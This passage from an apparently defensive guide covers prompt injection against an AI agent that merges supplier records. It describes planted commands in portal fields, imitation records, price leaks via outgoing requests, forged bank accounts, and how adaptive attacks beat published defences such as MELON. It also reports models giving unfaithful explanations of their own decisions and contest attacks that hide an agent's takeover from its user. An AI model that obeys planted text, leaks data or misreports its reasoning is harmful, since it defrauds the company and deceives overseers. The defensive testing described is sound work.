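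Warnings from an automated reviewer can also mislead. In the same tests, the reviewing model referred 14 forgeries to a person, but 13 of its reasons had nothing to do with the forged data. A steward who is warned about Tarnbeck's address and finds it correct may then be more likely to approve the false bank account.

Even people who can see the original material often miss attacks. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do tasks such as choosing the best job applicant or managing e-mail, using agents that had been compromised in advance. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios, apparently because they paid attention to how the agent worked and not to what it produced. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The most effective warnings interrupted the participant's work and were easy to check.

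A better approval screen helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. In one scenario, the user wanted to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. Planted text in a supplier's note made the agent copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient were permitted, so the request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know where the file's contents came from.

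| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

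Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but the estimated difference between the last two screens ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more, so it could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Each participant made only 12 decisions, and stewards who review proposals all day may do worse.

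Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was promoting as an alternative to manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

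This was a vendor's test of its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code they were working on. A steward who knows the suppliers may be more careful. An automated reviewer may not do as well with master data, because a merge based on forged data looks like any other merge, while a command that deletes files is recognisable from its text. The reviewing model that Choi and colleagues tested let most forgeries through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

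Users can be stricter when a decision deserves their attention. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A company could therefore ask stewards for fewer but more important decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests moving reviewers between tasks to reduce fatigue and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. A steward who still matches some suppliers by hand is more likely to notice an agent's odd match.

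### Explanations of matching decisions

Several products show stewards the model's reasons along with its proposal. clearMDM, for instance, offers AI-generated match scores and "match reasoning" for customer records in Salesforce. The reasons help only if they describe what decided the match.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this with three models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B) on ten datasets, mostly of products. Each model decided whether two records matched and scored how much each field had contributed to its decision. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring fields, a few at a time, and had the model decide again. If the scores were right, its accuracy should have dropped quickly. Their measure, which they called faithfulness, is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share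 of fields removed, so lower values are better.

The models' own explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 at the level of whole fields. Outside methods, which find the important fields by changing the records and observing the model's answers, consistently scored below 0.1. The models also had to describe a change to the records that would reverse their decision. Between 63% and 81% of these changes reversed it, compared with 82% to 100% for the outside methods, so the models were wrong about what would have changed their own answers in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

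With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations scored almost half a point worse on faithfulness when the matching decision was wrong than when it was right. The gap was only 0.09 with the third prompt, which included ten worked examples. The other two models showed little difference. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how it had calculated its scores, its answers usually described a formal statistical method that it had not carried out, and several described the numbers as placeholders.

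An explanation can suggest where a steward should look, but it isn't evidence that the match is correct. The model might cite the matching tax numbers as the reason for the Tarnbeck merge when a sentence in the delivery remarks decided it. The study included no attacks, and it tested scores and suggested changes rather than written comments, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen. But the explanations were unreliable even without attacks, so a company has no reason to expect better ones when someone is trying to deceive the model.

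The outside methods call the model many times for each pair. Teofili and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of ten to a hundred by using the model's own explanation to choose which changes to try first. A company that has to include free text in its prompts could use a simpler version. For each proposed merge, the software would repeat the comparison once with the free text left blank. If the answer changed, a steward would read the text. This would expose many planted commands, but not a misleading company name, because the model needs the name to make the comparison.

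### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 proposals in a month and five of them are hostile. A detector flags 90% of the hostile proposals and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it correctly flags 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 proposals and wrongly flags 9,995 × 0.01, or about 100. The share of alerts that are real is

4.5 / (4.5 + 99.95) ≈ 4.3%

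A steward would investigate about 23 alerts for each real one. After a few weeks of false alarms, the steward may start to dismiss alerts without a proper check, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. The results of Hossain and colleagues should also be treated with caution, because their participants saw harmful requests half the time, while only one proposal in 2,000 would be harmful at the manufacturer.

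Detecting more attacks barely improves the share of alerts that are real. If the detector caught all five, the share would be about 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, raising the share to about 31%. The manufacturer can also apply the detector to fewer proposals. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 would change a bank account, including all five hostile ones. If the detector checked only these, with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would produce about two false alarms, and about 70% of the alerts would be real.

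With only 200 such proposals, though, the company may not need a detector for bank details. Two employees could confirm all of them by telephone, which would also catch the one hostile proposal in ten that the detector misses.

### The approval screen

The software should take the raw values in the source records and their origins from the database and show both on the approval screen. For the Tarnbeck merge, the steward would see the account ending in 4471 from purchasing next to the one ending in 9026 from the portal, with the date and login for each entry. A planted command or an imitation record can't change these details, because the model doesn't supply them.

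Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the description of an action, using 15 language models as automated approvers. When the approvers saw the agent's own description, they caught 30% of attacks. When trusted software wrote the description from the action itself, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The test did not include people, who may read less carefully than a model does.

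The screen should also state the effect of the proposal, such as "future payments to Tarnbeck will go to the account ending in 9026". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A steward who sees only "merge 1184 and 2210" similarly can't see what the merge would do to the records.

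The screen should also show any free text that the model read, including characters that are normally invisible. A steward who sees an instruction to a computer program in the delivery remarks will know that something is wrong. The software should display the text without loading images or opening links, since either could send data out of the company. The model's reasons should appear in a separate box, labeled as the model's. The company could also hide them until the steward has made a first decision, so that the steward looks at the records before reading an argument for the merge.

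### How much an agent may do alone

Under graded autonomy, an agent may make some changes without approval but needs permission for others. CluedIn describes four levels, at which the agent can observe, recommend changes, make approved kinds of low-risk changes, or act more broadly under monitoring and with a way to reverse its work. The level depends on the action, so an agent could standardise telephone numbers without approval but need it to merge two customers.

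The main argument for this is that stewards have limited attention. If a steward has to approve every space that an agent removes from a tax number, important requests will be harder to notice. Trivial approvals may even make the company less safe by teaching stewards to approve requests without reading them. And if stewards can't keep up, the company may turn off approval altogether, as many users in the study of damaged files had done.

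However, the software may misjudge which changes are safe. Many systems rely on a confidence score from the model or the matching rules. For example, the documentation for an open-source matching tool by benseverndev-oss describes automatically merging pairs that score above 0.95, holding those between 0.75 and 0.95 for review, and rejecting the rest. This works well for records submitted in good faith, but an attacker can aim for a particular score. Someone who copies Tarnbeck's name and tax number will score very high, and the merge will go through without review. A blocked supplier that changes enough details will score below 0.75, and that match will be rejected without review too.

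Companies may also raise an agent's level because stewards almost always agree with it. CluedIn lists the approval rate as one measure for judging agents. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, not growing trust. An approval rate of 97% could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that stewards are approving its changes without checking them. The share of changes that staff later reverse is a better measure, though it counts only mistakes that someone has found. A company could learn more by having an experienced steward redo a random sample of matches without seeing the agent's answers.

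Changes that are safe individually can also be harmful together. An agent that may update telephone numbers without approval could replace Tarnbeck's number with the thief's, and finance staff would then call the thief to confirm the new bank account. Hossain and colleagues built their approval screen for this kind of problem, but when a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the screen, the same number as with an ordinary log.

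Graded autonomy is still better than asking a person to approve every change, if the company grades changes by their consequences and not by the model's confidence. The manufacturer could let the agent remove spaces from tax numbers, require a steward for merges and leave bank details to finance. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends considering whether an action can be undone. Edits to the delivery remarks are easy to undo, but they should still need approval, because Tarnbeck may read a price in them before anyone undoes the edit.

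## Security review of the whole pipeline

A security review examines what text typed into the supplier portal could make the whole system do, while a steward looking at the Tarnbeck merge decides whether two records describe the same firm. Reviewers test the pipeline before the company starts using it and again after important changes, and they can have a field removed, a permission withdrawn or the agent turned off. Stewards see only the proposals that reach them, so they cannot intervene if a planted sentence makes an agent reject a correct match on its own or send out a price in a domain lookup. The review also has to test the approval step, since people approve many harmful requests.

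The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes guidance on such tests. In the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, testers set the scope, study the system and identify threats before they design any attacks. A company that skips these steps will probably test the chat window, because people type there, and overlook the delivery remarks.

### Every field, writer and reader

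The reviewers start by listing every field, which people, programs and models can write it, and which can read it. The readers of the delivery remarks include staff, carriers, the matching agent, the warehouse's delivery assistant and the purchasing department's assistant.

Reviewers should base the list of text the agent reads on the permissions set in the database, because manuals go out of date. They should also read several complete prompts from the logs, because these contain text that people don't usually think of as a field, such as column descriptions. The list should also include file names, web pages and the agent's own comments.

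Next, the reviewers draw where the text goes:

```
portal → source record → matching agent → proposal → steward → golden record
golden record → payments system
golden record → delivery assistant → carriers
golden record → purchasing assistant → delivery remarks → portal
```

The last line is the most worrying because the supplier's text returns to the supplier after passing through a model that has access to the contract price. The drawing should also include programs that process stored values automatically, such as a document preview generator, because links in saved files were one way data could leave Microsoft 365 Copilot.

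### Where text, secrets and permissions meet

The reviewers then mark each place where a model reads untrusted text and can write or send something. This combination is enough to cause a wrong write. If the model can also read confidential data, it may disclose that data.

| Place | Untrusted text | Confidential data | Can write or send | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching agent | Name, tax number, remarks | Contract price, bank accounts | Draft merges, comments | Leave out remarks, price and accounts; test the rest |
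| Filling in countries | Address | None | Country field | Accept only country codes; test |
| Purchasing assistant | Remarks | Contract price | Delivery remarks | Remove the right to write |
| Delivery assistant | Remarks | Delivery schedule | Messages to carriers | Keep; test |
| Approval screen | Remarks, agent's comments | Both records | Image and link requests | Turn off images and links; test |

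To decide what to remove, the reviewers can follow David C's advice and work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

If the manufacturer followed this rule literally, the matching agent could not read the contract price after reading Tarnbeck's portal record, which would prevent the leak. But it also could not draft a merge, because suppliers are not allowed to merge records. It could still change the bank account in the portal, as anyone logged in as Tarnbeck can. The rule is more useful for questioning the agent's permissions. The reviewers list every permission the agent has that Tarnbeck lacks and keep only those that matching requires, such as reading the name in the purchasing record and drafting a merge.

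Input isolation can limit what an attacker achieves where the pipeline remains exposed. David C suggests that the job may not be suitable for a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

### A finding for Tarnbeck

The review produces findings that the system's owner can act on. This one concerns the purchasing assistant.

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Problem | The assistant reads text that suppliers write, can see internal contract prices, and can edit remarks that suppliers read |
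| Worst result | A supplier learns the most that the manufacturer will pay |
| Decision | Withdraw the assistant's right to edit remarks |
| Check | Log in as a test supplier and look for an invented price in every visible field |
| Remaining risk | A buyer might copy the assistant's answer into the remarks by hand |
| Review again if | The assistant gets a new tool, or the portal displays a new field |

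The owner should fix this even if nobody has made the attack work. The model may resist every planted command the testers try, but the manufacturer could replace that model next month, and the path from the remarks to the price and back would stay the same.

### Testing in a copy of the system

Testers need a copy of the system with the same prompts, rules and permissions but no connection to real payments, e-mail or partners. The copy should log and block every outgoing request, including domain lookups. Testers fill it with invented suppliers whose names, account numbers and prices appear nowhere else. They should plant only instructions that would be harmless if a record reached the live system, such as an instruction to link two invented firms.

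| What the testers plant | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|
| A command in the company name to merge two unrelated test suppliers | The agent drafts the merge |
| An imitation purchasing record in the address | A proposal contains a value found only in the imitation |
| A command to reveal an invented price | The price appears, in any form, in a field the supplier can read or in an outgoing request |
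| A false bank account in the portal | The account reaches the golden record without confirmation by two employees |

The false account tests the company's procedures more than its model. A test that uses only injected commands would leave out forged data, which many defences against such commands don't stop.

Software should check whether each attack succeeded by comparing the database before and after the trial and searching the record of outgoing requests, because the model's output is a poor guide. Eric (2026), a blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome, tried ten kinds of attack on a program that summarises text, five times each. In one run the output contained the exact phrase that was supposed to signal success, but the model had only quoted it while refusing, and had leaked nothing. Relying on the output could also miss a successful attack, because a model could follow a planted command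 and then describe the resulting merge as routine. Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this, since attacks can deceive that model too.

The testers should record whether each attack produces a proposal, gets past the steward, enters the golden record or reaches other systems. Even if stewards stop every bad proposal, the company should report how many the agent made, because stewards who know about a test are likely to be more careful than usual.

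Each attack also needs a control run with the same two records but without the planted text. Matching models make mistakes even without an attack, so a wrong merge that happens in both runs does not count as a successful attack.

Testers also have to measure accuracy on ordinary pairs, because a system that sends every pair to a steward would resist almost any attack on the agent but be useless. They can run a few hundred ordinary pairs with known answers, with each defence on and then off. With 300 pairs, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% means only six more errors, so testers should look at the pairs whose answers changed as well as the totals.

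*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, reports tests of five tasks an attacker might give an agent, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely between tasks. When CAISI staff tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. A test at the manufacturer should therefore give separate figures for wrong merges, changed bank accounts and leaked prices, and should repeat each attack.

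### Why fixed attack lists understate the risk

Many tests use a public list of known attacks, and developers can train against the same list. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead changes the attack to suit the defence, usually by trying a version, seeing how close it came to working and revising it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, some meant to stop jailbreaking and others prompt injection. The researchers used four methods to improve the attacks: calculating which changes to the text would help most, training a language model to write better attacks, having a model repeatedly alter the most promising ones, and holding an online competition that drew more than 500 people.

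The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
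|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

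Attackers can adapt to defences such as MELON, which runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text. The researchers' software got around this by adding a note that told the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was only summarising, so the tool calls appeared only in the real run.

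On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that relies on an automated testing tool should therefore also have someone who knows the matching system try to break it.

These rates are not forecasts for a supplier portal. The researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources, and when they attacked the filters, their software had access to each filter's confidence score. Tarnbeck's thief gets much less feedback. But several of the filters are available to anyone, so a thief could practise on a private copy before writing in the remarks. The study tested defences that try to make a model recognise or resist an attack, but not measures such as leaving the contract price out of the prompt, which work even when the model is deceived.

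Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another. The results were unflattering to at least one of these employers, since Model Armor is a Google product. Other researchers belonged to HackAPrompt, which runs human testing competitions and organised the one in this study, so it stands to benefit from the paper's recommendation to use human testers. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so faulty scoring is less likely to have inflated the results.

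CAISI found a similar gap with a single model. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks using some of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, then tested them on office tasks it had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's simulated bank, travel agency and workplace chat, so an attacker may not need to know a company's system in detail. Today's models are much more resistant, but testing them only with old attacks can still understate the risk.

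Salbego's October 2026 study of 14 models uses an adaptive method that isolates single variables. The manufacturer can apply the same idea by moving a planted command from the remarks to the company name while keeping the model, prompt and two suppliers the same. If the success rate changes, the field is the likely reason. Comparing two products with different models, prompts and filters would not show which difference mattered. The study appeared in eSecurity Planet, a trade publication that also recommends security products.

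The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest, designed with the British and American AI institutes and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model. Participants had to take control of the agent and hide the takeover from its user. For Tarnbeck, that would mean getting the agent to propose the merge without mentioning that the bank accounts differ. Gray Swan sells security services and benefits from alarming results, though the model developers' involvement makes a rigged contest unlikely. FrontierBreach, a test by another vendor, PromptArmor, also found attacks that still work on new models.

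A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an old problem has not come back. The manufacturer should save every attack that has worked on its own system and rerun them all after each change.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

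(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 300 trials the bound is 1%. If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, about one 300-trial test in twenty would still have no successful attacks. A lower bound matters if an attacker can keep trying, and bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

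Testers rarely have 300 independent trials. Ten attacks with 30 slightly different copies of each amount to only ten independent trials if all the copies of an attack succeed or fail together. The bound is then about 26%. If an attack succeeds and the developers fix the problem, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

A perfect set of trials does not measure resistance to attacks that the testers did not think of. The formula treats the 300 attacks as a random sample, so the bound applies only to the collection they came from, such as a public list or one testing team's ideas. Attackers don't draw at random from that collection. Spotlighting could have passed a test of fixed attacks, with a bound of a few per cent on its failure rate, and then failed more than 95% of the time once the attacker adapted. More trials of the same kind would have tightened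 that misleading bound without testing adaptive attacks.

The bound is more informative for checks made by ordinary code. If the software is supposed to accept only three answers from the model, reviewers can confirm this by reading the code. They still have to test whether the live system runs that code on every path.

### What official guidance asks for

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C asks companies to make developers aware of prompt injection, limit a model's actions with ordinary software, make attacks harder and monitor the system. He links these steps to a European standard on AI security, ETSI TS 104 223. He warns against filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

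In August, OWASP published the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running, but would not have made the list if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says that companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones become public. That may be true, but the count could also be low because criminals have so far found easier ways to steal.

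The evidence is stronger for giving agents fewer rights. OWASP moved "excessive agency", meaning too many tools, permissions or freedom to act, from sixth place to third. A co-founder of Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity and several of the project's sponsors sell security products, but removing tools and permissions doesn't require buying anything. OWASP's *Resources Library* offers a testing manual with eight phases, including planning, mapping the places open to attack and assessing the impact.

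*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's newest document on the subject, is still a draft. It defines terms and classifies attacks by their stage, goal and the attacker's knowledge, and reviewers can use this classification to find gaps in a test plan. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026). NIST is also preparing versions of its general catalogue of security controls for AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. Its recent documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", so a company needs to search for both terms.

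The three bodies differ on whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. David C doubts it because of how language models process text. OWASP tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, which is sensible whether or not a complete fix is possible. OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel goes further in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, calling prompt injection an unsolved problem in the models' architecture. CAISI calls hijacked agents "a persistent challenge" and asks for more testing of defences, but doesn't predict whether any defence will ever be complete.

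David C would distrust a vendor's promise to stop prompt injection, and CAISI's approach would be to test the product with new attacks. The manufacturer can do both when it buys such a product, but neither would justify giving the matching agent access to the contract price.

### When to review again

A review describes the system as it was on the day of the test. The manufacturer should reopen it after any of these changes:

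- A new model, or a new version of the same one, which may follow text that the old one ignored. All the attacks need another run.
- A new source, such as a partner's supplier list, because more people can then write text that the agent reads.
- A new field in the prompt or in the portal, since either can complete a path between a supplier and a secret.
- A new connection or tool, such as web search.
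- A change to the prompt, the permissions or the rules for automatic approval.

Some of these changes happen without the company's decision. A provider may update a model, or a vendor may turn on a new feature by default. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the company should choose a fixed model version where the provider offers one. For a new field, reviewers usually need to review only the paths that the field joins.

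A published attack on a similar product is another reason for a review, even if the vendor has fixed the flaw. A year after Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak, SalesBleed got data out of Agentforce by a different route, starting from the same kind of web form. The manufacturer should look for other routes as well as confirming that the old attack fails.

### Monitoring and recovery

Investigators can't reconstruct an attack without knowing what the model read. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, its tool calls and its requests to other software. The opinion article *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) adds the values passed to each tool. The company has to delete these logs on schedule and restrict who can read them.

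Failed tool calls are worth monitoring because attackers usually need several attempts. At the manufacturer, warning signs would include a merge that names a supplier number not in the prompt, a refused attempt to write to the bank-account field, or a portal user who rewrites the delivery remarks five times in a week. The company can also keep a fake supplier with a fake contract price in the live system and block that supplier from orders and payments. No legitimate process needs to send that price anywhere, so a filter on outgoing data can raise an alarm whenever it appears. The security team should occasionally trigger these alarms to make sure they still work.

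NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides the work on an incident into five stages, which are preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The three US agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. They define an incident as significant unauthorised action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A successful injection at Tarnbeck would fall outside that definition because an attacker would have directed it, but the stages still suit it.

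Suppose a steward finds a planted command in Tarnbeck's remarks. The company first stops the agent from writing, holds payments to any supplier whose bank details changed recently, and closes the portal login. It saves the logs and a copy of the record before anyone cleans them, because it will need the exact text and its date to find everything else.

Then it has to find every copy of the text. A search for the whole sentence will miss copies that a field cut short or a program normalised, so staff should search for several short, unusual fragments, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. A model may also have summarised or translated the text, leaving no fragment to find. For those copies, staff need to follow the record's number and origin labels along the paths in the reviewers' drawing. The places to check include:

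- the source records and the golden record
- the warehouse, purchasing and payments systems, and any partner that receives the data
- the agent's comments and any notes it keeps between tasks
- the search index, the test sets and the training files
- backups, which could bring the text back when someone restores them

Staff should delete the command from the portal first. If they clean the golden record while the command is still there, the next update may copy it back. They should also block further updates from that portal record, then work outwards through the copies and search again.

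Removing the injected text doesn't undo the decisions it influenced. The company can find those decisions in the agent's logs, rerun the comparisons without the text, and send any that come out differently to a steward. An unchanged result doesn't prove that the match was right, so changes to bank accounts still need a telephone call.

Before the agent resumes writing, the testers should repeat the attack and try new versions of it in the copy of the system. The three agencies likewise recommend checking and strengthening an agent's containment before restarting it. The manufacturer should tell Tarnbeck that someone used its login, and warn the partners that received the text, since their own models may already have read it.
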